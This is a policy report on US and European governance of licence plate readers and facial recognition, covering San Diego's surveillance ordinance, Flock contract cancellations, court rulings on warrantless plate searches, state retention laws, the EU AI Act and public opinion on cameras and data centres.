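The streetlight cameras led San Diego to pass its Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance unanimously in August 2022. Departments had one year to take the surveillance technologies they already used through its approval process. They had listed about 400 technologies, more than half of them in the police department, and the preliminary list included video-meeting software and internet search engines.

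By July 2023, more than 300 items still needed review and none had reached the council. The law required staff to submit at least one a month, and at that minimum pace 300 reviews would take 25 years. KPBS (2023) reported that the council moved the deadline to September 2026 and narrowed the definition of surveillance technology.

In January 2024, the council made more changes, exempting security cameras at public buildings and a police database that Customs and Border Protection can also use, according to Courthouse News. It also exempted city staff on federal task forces. Officials said departments needed clear direction and had to keep operating. Seth Hall of the TRUST SD Coalition, which helped write the law, called the changes a "wrecking ball", Government Technology reported.

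The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2023) supported cutting paperwork as long as the changes did not undermine the law's purpose. It thought the ACLU lawyers who wrote the model for the law might have had no experience of city purchasing. On that reasoning, exempting search engines makes sense, but a database that a federal immigration agency can use is much closer to what the law was meant to expose.

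The board had also advised the council in 2023 to reject the police policy on plate readers, according to DSA San Diego, a socialist group that campaigns against the cameras. The city installed 500 streetlight cameras with Flock's software anyway. Tamrat reported that on 9 December 2025, after nearly six hours of testimony and debate, the council voted 5–3 to keep all 54 of the police department's surveillance technologies.

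Less than a year later the council ended the Flock system. A committee voted against it on 21 October 2026, though the mayor could still veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*). The full council voted 7–0 on 16 November, with two members absent. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off its fixed plate readers.

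The ordinance was in force for both votes, so it cannot by itself explain the change. Several members changed their minds as concern grew about privacy and police abuse, according to *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026). Fear of the Trump administration's immigration crackdown added to the pressure. The law probably kept the issue under discussion by giving opponents a yearly report to study and a regular occasion to speak.

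### The objection about delay and cost

Police and city managers say that these laws use up staff time on tools nobody worries about. In 2023 San Diego's mayor's office told the council that reviews were taking hundreds of hours and that few residents came to the meetings, StateScoop reported. The budget analyst had estimated that the police and the city attorney's office might need one or two extra staff, at $100,000 to $150,000 each. The city had already budgeted $162,000 for a manager to run the process. If a council turned down a building's security cameras, the city might also have to pay for guards instead.

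Oversight costs little compared with the camera systems. Two extra staff at the top of the range and the manager would cost San Diego $462,000 a year, while Oakland's Flock contract alone averages $1.125 million a year. Delay is a stronger complaint, but the laws limit it. In both cities, staff can go to the council if the board makes no recommendation within 90 days, and the emergency exception covers urgent cases.

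San Diego's trouble came mostly from sending 300 very different items through one process. Its board now ranks existing technologies by their likely impact, so it can review plate readers first and the meeting software later. Police can also present a policy at one central meeting and broadcast it to other districts, with an officer at each site to answer questions, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). Low attendance at routine meetings is a poor measure of public interest, since the hearing on the police technologies lasted nearly six hours.

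### How many places have cancelled?

The most quoted count of cancellations comes from Secure Justice, a campaign group that Hofer now runs. It lists 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, including 165 in the first eight months of 2026. Ninety dropped it in August, about four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

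This is a campaigner's count. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* relies on a spreadsheet that the campaign's supporters help to maintain, and it counts broadly, including suspensions and contracts that places chose not to renew. It dates each entry by the vote, the announcement or the news report, so some of the cameras may still be standing. It does not count places that decided to keep Flock. KTVU's *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension* (2026) reports that supervisors in Alameda County, which includes Oakland, voted 3–2 on 30 June 2026 to extend their Flock contract.

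Flock replied that new city contracts had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. If Secure Justice's count of 165 losses is right, Flock would have gained about 1,650 cities in eight months, a third of the 5,000 communities it says use its products. That seems too many, so the company probably counts losses more narrowly. It has not published the number of new customers. The network could still be growing even as more cities leave, because 214 departures are only about 4 per cent of 5,000.

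### Denver, Albany and Plymouth

Denver kept plate readers but replaced Flock with Axon, with new limits on retention and on sharing with federal authorities. The change addresses the complaint that federal agents could access the data, and it lets police keep a tool they value. It does not help residents who object to any record of their journeys, and the limits will work only if Axon's software applies them.

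Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, California, also turned down a replacement for Flock. Its Flock contract was about to end, and the city had invited bids from vendors that had a record of openness and could offer a public dashboard on how police used the data. Six companies replied, and the police proposed a contract with Motorola that would have cut the number of cameras from 34 to 24, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026).

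Police chief Greg Galliano told the council on 8 September 2026 that the cameras had helped with hit-and-runs and burglaries, and that California's rules were among the strictest in the country. Four members voted against the contract, and the vice-mayor abstained because she wanted more data. Councilman John Miki said residents trusted the police but not the companies or others who might access the records. Robin López, another member, said another agency using Flock had wrongly flagged his plate as belonging to a stolen vehicle.

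Albany had done much of what an ordinance requires, with competing bids, fewer cameras and a public hearing, and its council still rejected the plan. Better terms can address objections to a particular vendor's conduct, but Albany's main fear was that immigration agents would get the data, and a dashboard could not rule that out.

In Plymouth, Minnesota, the process started when the motoring journalist Joel Feder and his wife were mistakenly stopped in June 2026. *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (Feder, 2026) reports that the council voted 6–1 on 22 September to cancel its Flock contract. Feder is hardly neutral, but he quotes Mayor Jeff Wosje, who cast the only vote against and said he was weighing residents' safety against "basically the bad PR that Flock has".

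The police chief, Eric Fadden, had also defended the system. By then his department had stopped sharing its data with about 36 other departments because some counties' cameras had been searched for immigration purposes.

Cameras can stay up after a city cancels its contract. Fadden suspended his officers' accounts the next morning, told Flock of the decision and then sent a formal letter. Apart from some contact with a local representative, he heard nothing for more than a week, so he had staff unplug the cameras. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that they were still on their poles a month after the vote. Flock owns them and had not told the city when it would remove them. In August, residents of El Cerrito, California, were also demanding that Flock take down cameras that had stayed up past the removal deadline (Bailey, 2026, *El Cerrito residents demand removal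 of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*).

San Diego's exit went faster. By noon on the day after the vote, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. That Friday, Flock confirmed it had disconnected its services. The city is keeping records that police had already saved as evidence and working with Flock to erase the rest. Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras, will remove them at no charge.

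### What Flock changed in August 2026

Flock announced new safeguards in August, while cancellations were rising. It told Axios that the safeguards followed a year of listening to customers, communities and civil liberties groups. The main changes still leave much up to each police department.

| Flock's change | What the department still has to do |
|---|---|
| New police customers delete records after seven days by default | Existing customers must shorten their own retention period |
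| The tool that flags suspicious searches becomes mandatory | Someone must read the warnings, investigate and act |
| Officers must enter a case code by the end of 2026 | Someone must check that the search fits the case |

The shorter default retention period is the most useful change because it works even if nobody is watching for misuse. A stalker or a hacker can't find deleted records. But cities that already had cameras get the shorter period only if they ask for it, and those are the cities where residents are complaining. The other two changes depend on an honest supervisor, and in Braselton, Georgia, the officer accused of misusing the system was the police chief.

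None of the three changes requires a department to show its council anything. A city could add that requirement to a surveillance ordinance or to the contract. DeFlock, a national campaign against the cameras, rejected the package and posted that the cameras "are coming down". Changing how long the data is stored does not address the objection of people who think police should not record every passing car.

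### The contract terms that matter

Most cities have no surveillance ordinance, so the contract may be the only place where a council can set the rules. The recent disputes suggest what the contract should cover.

| Subject | What the city should get in writing | The case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The city controls the records, and may switch off and take down the cameras itself | Plymouth could unplug cameras but had to ask Flock to collect them |
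| Sharing | A list of agencies with access, complete logs of outside searches, and a penalty for any access beyond the list | Pflugerville's settings and reports missed searches by hundreds of agencies |
| New features | No new search tool, camera type or connection without the council's approval | Oakland's contract would have added new cameras and private video to a plate-reader network |
| Deletion | A retention period, and written proof of deletion when the contract ends | San Diego had to arrange the erasure with Flock after its vote |
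| Removal | A date for taking down the equipment, with a charge for each day of delay | Cameras in El Cerrito stayed up past the deadline |
| Ending early | The right to leave without proving that the vendor broke the contract | Plymouth acted over a mistaken stop that Flock blamed partly on officers' checks |

A daily charge for late removal would have given Flock a reason to answer Plymouth's letter. The penalty for unauthorised access matters more but is harder to enforce, because the city usually learns of a breach from the vendor's own logs. The city should therefore also have the right to send in an independent auditor.

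Vendors have the most reason to accept such terms before a city signs or renews a contract. San Francisco's Flock contract comes up for renewal in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026).

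## What do courts and privacy laws require of camera networks?

The US Constitution and state statutes apply to camera networks regardless of the contract between a city and its vendor, which binds only those two parties. American judges have mostly let police search licence plate records without a warrant, but in October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma refused to allow it.

### When stored sightings become a search

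The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government. Police normally need a warrant to use a method that counts as a "search", and a judge grants one only on good evidence that the search will help to solve a crime. The amendment places no limit on methods that don't count as searches. To decide which methods do, courts since *Katz v. United States* (1967) have asked whether a person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

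Drivers on public roads have little privacy under this test. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a container and followed the car carrying it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car. A single photograph of a number plate is even more clearly not a search, since state law requires drivers to display the plate. The harder question is whether thousands of stored photographs can reveal something that no passer-by could have learned. In *Knotts* the Court said different principles might apply if police adopted "dragnet type" surveillance.

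In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks. The Court ruled against them because they had physically interfered with the car. But five justices, in separate opinions, also thought that tracking a car for so long invaded the driver's privacy, even on public roads. Police could always tail a suspect, but the cost kept them from following many people for weeks.

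*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made that view law for mobile phones. Officers investigating a series of robberies obtained, without a warrant, 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone, an average of 101 a day. The Court held that getting seven days or more of such records is a search, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It stressed that the records covered everyone and let police look back in time, so officers did not have to choose a suspect in advance. But it said its decision did not call ordinary security cameras into question.

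The closest precedent for plate-reader networks is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore had hired a company that photographed about 90 per cent of the city from planes for around 12 hours a day and kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as dots, but police could follow a dot and work out who it was from where it went. A closely divided federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, held that searching these records without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The ruling binds federal judges in Virginia, where the main lawsuit over Flock's cameras began.

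### Norfolk's 176 cameras

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued the city in October 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Institute for Justice represents them. They argued that photographing every passing car and keeping the records for weeks let police reconstruct people's lives, which made the system as a whole, rather than any single photograph, a warrantless search.

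Norfolk had 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, mostly at busy junctions, in commercial areas and near motorway ramps. Police could also use 43 privately owned cameras. The city kept records for 30 days until July 2025, when a new state law cut the period to 21. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the city's cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times.

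In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia let the case proceed in February 2025 but ruled for the city on 27 January 2026. He compared what the cameras captured with the tracking in earlier cases. They read each of the two residents' full plates two or three times a day on average, compared with 101 daily locations in *Carpenter*. On days with more than one reading, the readings were typically 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. The cameras did not show where most trips began or ended, even though the residents' cars were among the 5 per cent that Norfolk's cameras read most often.

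The residents replied that police could fill the gaps with other evidence, such as doorbell footage. Davis rejected this argument because the more police must rely on other evidence, the less the cameras themselves reveal. He accepted that a denser network, such as one with a camera at every corner, could be unconstitutional, but wrote that in Norfolk the answer was "not today".

The ruling also shows how hard it is for an ordinary driver to bring such a case. Davis held that the residents could challenge the collection of their records, because the cameras photographed them constantly, but not police searches of those records, because no officer had looked them up outside the lawsuit. The city argued that unsearched photographs reveal nobody's movements, so collection alone could never legally count as a search. Davis did not need to decide that question. If the city is right, the people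 with the best chance of winning are those who learn that police have searched for them, in practice mostly criminal defendants.

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, and Soyfer and Frommer (2026) set out the pair's case in April in *Opening Brief of Appellants*. Two outside briefs followed a week later. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* argues that the system's reach makes its use a search. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes a joint brief with EFF on how connected databases with different retention periods pool location records. The appeal was still pending in early October 2026, according to Smalley (2026) in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*.

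### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

While the Norfolk appeal was pending, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police looking for a bank robber in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the bank. The Court held that obtaining about two hours of one man's phone location was a search. It rejected the government's argument that a short period should be exempt, and said it had never applied the Fourth Amendment only when an intrusion "goes too far".

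That reasoning weakens the Norfolk decision, which depended on the number of readings. *Chatrie* also makes it harder to defend a search by arguing that an officer looked at only a few records, because the officer could have picked them from a database covering everyone.

But the Court also gave cities a strong counterargument. It distinguished *Knotts* partly because police had followed the car in that case only on public roads, while a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' surgeries. Plate readers do not follow anyone indoors, so *Chatrie* leaves open whether a record of public journeys needs the same protection, and both sides can cite it.

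The 6–3 vote doesn't settle the matter either, because Justice Neil Gorsuch would have relied on Chatrie's property interest in his location records (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Drivers would struggle to make that argument about photographs that belong to a city.

### Oklahoma and Alabama

In May 2026 a Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signalling. Her car had a California plate, so he looked it up in Flock's national database before stopping her. The database showed more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. He questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. On 1 October Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence. She held that the Flock search was unconstitutional without a warrant, citing *Chatrie* repeatedly.

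Fifty sightings in a month are fewer than two a day, slightly below the rate in Norfolk, so the two judges disagreed about more than the number of cameras. Davis asked how much of a person's life the records covered. Hill was more concerned that police could record everyone's movements over a long period and search them later for any reason. Kyle's case illustrates that danger, because the deputy looked up her month of travel with no evidence of a crime beyond a traffic violation.

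Hill's decision does not bind other judges, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn it. In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama refused to follow it in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Lewis held that each reading was only a snapshot on a public road and that he could not speculate about what Flock's network might become.

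Two weeks earlier, the law professor Matthew Tokson had argued that recent federal and state cases suggested the cameras were unconstitutional (Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*). Courts may be changing direction, but the older rulings still heavily favour the police. A federal judge in New York found in 2025 that nearly every court to consider the question had held that querying a licence plate database was not a search under the Fourth Amendment.

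A rule requiring warrants would restrict some police uses of the cameras much more than others. Alerts about a stolen car would probably still be allowed, since they compare one reading with a list. Searching a month of journeys would need evidence beforehand, which detectives often lack early in an investigation. Such a rule would also do little for people already convicted, because courts often admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith. According to NC Criminal Law, even Chatrie will probably gain nothing from his victory.

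### Four state laws

State legislators can limit how long police keep records without waiting for courts to decide what the Fourth Amendment requires, and their choices vary widely.

| State | How long police may keep ordinary records | Permitted uses | Who may receive the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | Mainly checking passing cars against wanted lists | Nobody, once the system has erased them |
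| Virginia | 21 days | Suspected crimes, missing or endangered people, and certain hot-list alerts | Law enforcement agencies in Virginia |
| California | 60 days for the highway patrol; local agencies set their own period | Those in the agency's published policy | Public agencies in California |
| Georgia | 30 months | Law enforcement purposes | Other law enforcement agencies |

If cameras read a car twice a day, police in Virginia would hold about 42 readings of it at any time, police in Georgia could hold about 1,800, and police in New Hampshire would rarely hold more than one. New Hampshire's system can still alert an officer to a stolen car, but a detective who learns of a burglary the next morning has nothing to search. Judging by Flock's figures, a seven-day limit would still allow most searches made without a full plate.

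All these limits have exceptions for evidence. In Norfolk, records that an officer downloads from Flock can stay on file after the 21 days, so a short retention period protects only drivers whose records no officer has downloaded.

Penalties also differ by state. In Virginia and Georgia, deliberate misuse is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. In California, anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $2,500, plus legal costs. Prosecution suits a stalker, while a lawsuit is more useful against a department whose policy breaks the sharing rules. Either remedy depends on someone discovering the violation.

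Privacy rules can have little effect when nobody checks compliance, as in California. A state law in force since 2016 lets local agencies share plate records only with other public agencies. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, interprets this as excluding federal and out-of-state agencies. The state auditor examined four police agencies in 2020 and found that none fully complied. Of the 320 million images that Los Angeles police had stored, 99.9 per cent showed vehicles that were not on a hot list of vehicles sought by police at the time.

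In 2022, after residents sued, the Marin County sheriff agreed to stop sharing records outside California. In October 2025, nearly ten years after the law took effect, Bonta sued the city of El Cajon for continuing to share its records with police in other states. The same month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made local police delete most records after 60 days.

Davis treated the limits that elected legislators set in Virginia's statute as some evidence of what Virginians consider reasonable. A moderate privacy law can therefore make it harder to argue that the surveillance it permits is unconstitutional, an effect that the Virginia law's supporters may not have wanted. Davis added that such a law could not settle the constitutional question.

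### Live facial recognition under the EU AI Act

European law is much more specific about cameras that recognise faces. The EU AI Act, whose bans took effect in February 2025, forbids police to use "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, with only three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

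Even then, the country must first pass its own law allowing the practice. Police need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use, which must be limited in time and place. In an emergency they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. They may look only for specific people, so a general watch list of everyone with an unpaid fine would be illegal.

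The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Police generally need authorisation within 48 hours to search recordings for a suspect's face, and the four-year threshold does not apply. A force that cannot scan a crowd live may therefore be able to search video of the same crowd afterwards. The Act also lets each country decide whether to fine its own public authorities.

Plate readers fall outside the ban because a number plate is not a feature of the body, but data protection law covers them because a plate can identify the registered owner. In 2018 Germany's Constitutional Court went further, holding that checking a plate against a wanted list interferes with the driver's rights even when there is no match and police delete the reading at once. It struck down parts of three states' laws but did not ban the checks. An American court would probably not have treated the same check as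 a search, so it would not have asked whether the check was justified.

### What an impact assessment must contain

Before starting surveillance that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, a European public body must write a data protection impact assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to councils and companies, requires it to include:

- a description of what the system will do with personal data, and why
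- an assessment of whether that is necessary and proportionate to the purpose
- an assessment of the risks to the people affected
- the safeguards that will reduce those risks

Police follow a separate EU directive, which requires their impact assessments to cover fewer things, namely a description of the data processing, its risks and the safeguards. The directive separately requires police to collect no more data than their purpose needs. If a high risk remains, they must consult the data protection regulator before they begin.

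An assessment of a plate-reader network would have to justify how long the network keeps its records. A police force that wanted to keep them for 30 days would need to explain why seven were not enough. The assessment would also have to cover the risks of officers looking up former partners and of hot lists being out of date.

The process has some of the weaknesses of an environmental review. The police force that wants the cameras writes the assessment and usually does not have to publish it. American surveillance ordinances require a similar report, but it must be presented to elected officials in public.

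### The Bridges case and British rules

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was shopping in December 2017 when he passed a South Wales Police van using live facial recognition. He was in range of the cameras again at a protest three months later. He was not on a watch list, and the system would have deleted his facial data almost immediately. The force may have scanned about 500,000 faces over 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018.

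The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020, on three grounds. The force's policies left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras, so its use of them was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The force's impact assessment was defective because it wrongly assumed no breach of the right to privacy. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its legal duty to consider equality required.

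Bridges lost on proportionality because the court thought the effect on him was negligible and the potential benefit great. It refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned. Police could still use facial recognition after the judgment, provided they wrote better rules.

The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, published national guidance on facial recognition in 2022, covering watch lists, locations and approval. Officers can depart from the guidance if they have good reason, and police use of the technology has grown under it. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework, including when police may use facial recognition and who should oversee them. Parliament had not yet written rules for the technology, but the government was already planning to give forces more camera vans.

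A test of necessity does not always produce strict limits. Police using Britain's older plate-reader network can normally keep records for up to a year, about 17 times as long as Virginia allows.

### Which harms each approach misses

Under the American test, small amounts of information count for little, even when they are revealing. One plate reading outside an abortion clinic can matter more to a driver than 60 readings on her way to work, but under the Norfolk ruling neither comes close to showing the whole of her movements. The Fourth Amendment also generally does not restrict a shop or residents' association that collects plate readings for itself. A wrongful stop raises the separate question of whether the officers acted reasonably, and the driver usually has to sue afterwards.

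European law applies earlier, when police collect the data, and they must justify collecting it even if nobody looks at it. The law can also address bias in the software, which is irrelevant to whether a search occurred. But the police force first assesses its own system, and a court may later give it considerable leeway. The Bridges ruling also considered the effect on each person separately, so a small loss of privacy for each of 500,000 people weighed no more than the same loss for one. This test can miss the effect of constant surveillance on public life.

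Neither approach reliably catches an authorised officer who lies about the reason for a search. In Braselton, Georgia, a warrant rule would have made the police chief's searches for his former girlfriend illegal, but Georgia already treated misuse as a crime. A more effective barrier would have been software that required a warrant number to open a travel history, which a court could check against its own records, or a three-minute retention period, which would have left him almost nothing to find.

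## Is local consent the right test?

A driver in Norfolk never agreed to the city's cameras, and American law did not require her agreement. A New Jersey household whose electricity bill rose because of data centres had not agreed to them either. Opponents of both systems say that people should have been asked, but they don't always agree on which people.

### Who would have to agree?

Consent could take at least four forms, and each can leave someone worse off.

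| Form of consent | Who decides | Who can lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual agreement | Each person affected | Everyone who wanted the project, because one refusal stops it |
| Vote of representatives | A council or county board | Residents who learn the terms too late, and neighbours outside the boundary |
| Referendum | The town's voters | The few who live closest, if the rest want the tax revenue |
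| Negotiated agreement, usually with compensation | A developer and local groups | People whom none of the groups represents |

Individual agreement is the strictest form of consent, and neither data centres nor camera networks could work if they required it. Hardly any household can leave the regional grid when capacity prices rise. Cayce Myers, a Virginia Tech professor, told PBS that Americans increasingly encounter technologies like Flock cameras whether they want to or not. A camera network could delete the plates of drivers who opted out, but car thieves would opt out too.

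Privacy scholars had already seen this problem online, where people accept terms they haven't read. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Daniel Solove argued that even careful people can't protect their privacy one decision at a time, because they deal with too many organisations and because harm often comes from combining facts that seem trivial alone, such as plate readings. Helen Nissenbaum, in *Privacy in Context* (2010), proposed judging whether information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from. Neighbours have always seen each other's cars come and go, but few people who park on a street expect a police officer in another state to have a record of their journeys over a month.

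In *Panvasive Surveillance, Political Process Theory, and the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2014), the law professor Christopher Slobogin suggested a substitute for individual consent. When police watch large numbers of people they don't suspect, he argued, a legislature that represents those people should authorise the programme, limit officers' discretion and make sure it applies evenly. A surveillance ordinance does much of this for a city's residents, but not for people from elsewhere who drive past its cameras.

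### Lessons from waste sites

Governments have long faced the same question with waste facilities, which most people accept are necessary but few want nearby. Under a 1980 Massachusetts law, developers of hazardous waste plants had to negotiate compensation with the host town. If the talks failed, an arbitrator could set the terms, so the town had little power to refuse. No developer ever built a plant under the law.

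Offering money can reduce support. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a proposed nuclear waste repository in their area, and about 51 per cent said yes. When they added a payment of several thousand francs a year to each resident, support fell to about 25 per cent, and a higher offer changed almost nobody's mind. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), they concluded that payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty.

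Voluntary siting has a better record. Alberta invited towns to volunteer for a hazardous waste plant and let them withdraw. Swan Hills voted 79 per cent in favour in 1982, and the plant opened in 1987. Finland gives municipalities a veto over nuclear waste repositories, and the council of Eurajoki agreed to one in 2000 by 20 votes to 7. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors and received tax revenue from them.

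A willing town can still expose unwilling neighbours to harm. After a leak of toxic chemicals at Swan Hills in 1996, the province advised people to limit how much local game and fish they ate. That advice most affected First Nations people who hunted in the area and had no vote in the town.

A state could copy this process for data centres by publishing its conditions, inviting towns to apply and letting them drop out before a final vote. Land prices would probably rise because owners would know that a project was coming, but developers would get a town that wanted the project.

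### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to consent than a town does. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on governments to consult them in good faith "in order to obtain their free and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their lands. Consent is free if it is given without pressure, and informed if it is given with knowledge of the likely effects. The right belongs to a people as a whole and rests on their right to govern themselves, whereas an American town has only the powers that its state gives it.

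Governments dispute whether this right amounts to a veto. The United States endorsed the declaration in 2010 but said it required meaningful consultation, not necessarily agreement. Canada went further when choosing a site for its nuclear waste. In 2024 the organisation responsible selected one in Ontario after both the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed to continue. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, then went to court, arguing that the site was on its territory too.

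Data centres have begun to raise the same issue. In January 2025 the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected to Wonder Valley, a huge AI data-centre project on its traditional territory that Alberta's government had welcomed. The nation objected partly because nobody had properly consulted it.

A town can't claim the right to free, prior and informed consent, but the standard is still a useful check on its consent. If a council signs a non-disclosure agreement and annexes the land before residents hear of the project, the town's consent is neither prior nor informed.

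### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans oppose a data centre near them, though the size of the majority depends on the question. The table compares five polls from 2026: Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, the *Data Center Opinion Project* from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* and Heatmap's latest survey.

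| Poll | When | What people judged | Opposed | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | Building data centres for AI in their local area | 71% | – |
| National Security Institute | June | "Construction of a new data center in your local area" to support AI | 65% | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | Building new data centres in their area | 61% | 49% in February–March |
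| Heatmap | Early October | A data centre near their home | 71% | 42% in August 2025 |
| Politico | October | Data centres within three miles of their home | 50% | 28% in January |

Gallup and Annenberg both polled people in March, but Gallup found opposition 22 points higher. Annenberg offered the option of neither supporting nor opposing a data centre, and about 30 per cent chose it or gave no answer. Among those who chose a side, 70 per cent were opposed, almost the same as in Gallup's poll. Many people therefore had no firm view in the spring, and the level of opposition the polls measured depended on which answers they offered.

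Opposition has since grown. A year before the October survey, Heatmap found 43 per cent in favour of a local data centre and 42 per cent against, according to Pluribus News. Opposition reached 75 per cent in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). By October, support had risen for the first time in more than a year (Heatmap's *The No. 1 Reason Americans Would Support a Data Center* (2026)). Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from 23 November, reports lower opposition, but a different pollster ran the survey, so it doesn't show that opposition is still falling.

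People object more to data centres that are closer to home. Stockton University found that New Jersey voters were split 40–40 on data centres nationally, while 52 per cent opposed them in the state and 65 per cent in their own town (reported in Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

Plate readers divide people more evenly. The National Policing Institute's *The public has an opinion on ALPR cameras* reports that 54.4 per cent of 1,435 adults opposed police use of them in their community and 34.6 per cent supported it. Yet nearly 60 per cent would keep existing programmes, according to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition*. In a YouGov survey of 20,000 people, 46 per cent opposed the cameras and 38 per cent supported them, whereas supporters had outnumbered opponents the year before (Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose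 Automated Police License Plate Readers*).

A survey by the camera maker Hanwha Vision found that 77.9 per cent supported plate readers, but nearly half of those supporters insisted on strict rules (98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?*). Roughly 40 per cent therefore support them without conditions, which is close to YouGov's figure. The two polls' results are closer than their headlines suggest, and many people would accept the cameras if they trusted the rules.

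### Why opinion turned

Resentment of technology companies is much older than the protests against data centres and AI-linked cameras, so it doesn't explain why opinion moved so far in a single year. Many writers see the two protests as one revolt against technology companies that have grown too powerful, an explanation that Selinger and Ramjee (2026) call "aggrieved populism" in *Americans Shrugged Off Surveillance. Then Came Flock and Data Centers*. It fits the complaint that nobody asked residents. Lundry reports an October poll, paid for by OpenAI, in which 28 per cent of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 per cent named data centres themselves.

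Another explanation, offered by Nilay Patel, editor of The Verge, is that data centre construction has become "a proxy for the public's feelings about AI". The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own merits but used data centres to judge the AI industry. In Heatmap's October poll, people viewed data centres for streaming, online banking and GPS much more favourably than those for AI.

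Annenberg's results count against the theory that opposition to data centres is a stand-in for worry about AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed. Heavy AI users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country (29 per cent against 54 per cent), but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60 per cent against 64 per cent). Gallup found that half of opponents mentioned the use of water, energy and other resources, while far fewer mentioned AI.

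A Harvard survey from November 2025 also found that people judged data centres much as they judged other large projects. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centres scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and online shopping warehouses at 0.61 (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026). Opinion has changed so much since then that the Harvard and Virginia findings could both have been right at the time. Dislike of AI probably makes a data centre less welcome than a similar building, but it explains little of the recent rise in opposition.

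Selinger and Ramjee's own explanation is "salience", or how visible a technology's harms are. People usually get used to a technology because its benefits are immediate and its harms seem distant. Each small loss of privacy makes the next one easier to accept. Cameras on poles near homes and shops reversed this by making surveillance visible, while the promised safety gains looked small beside reports of police abuse.

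Visibility helps to explain why people who let their phones track them object to a camera on a pole, but it explains opposition to data centres less well. About 38 per cent of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, but only 8 per cent say they know for sure that one is near their home, according to Fortune (2026). Most people probably learned about data centres from the news and from campaigns rather than by seeing one. If so, the visibility of data centres is partly a result of the backlash, which makes it hard to test whether visibility caused the backlash.

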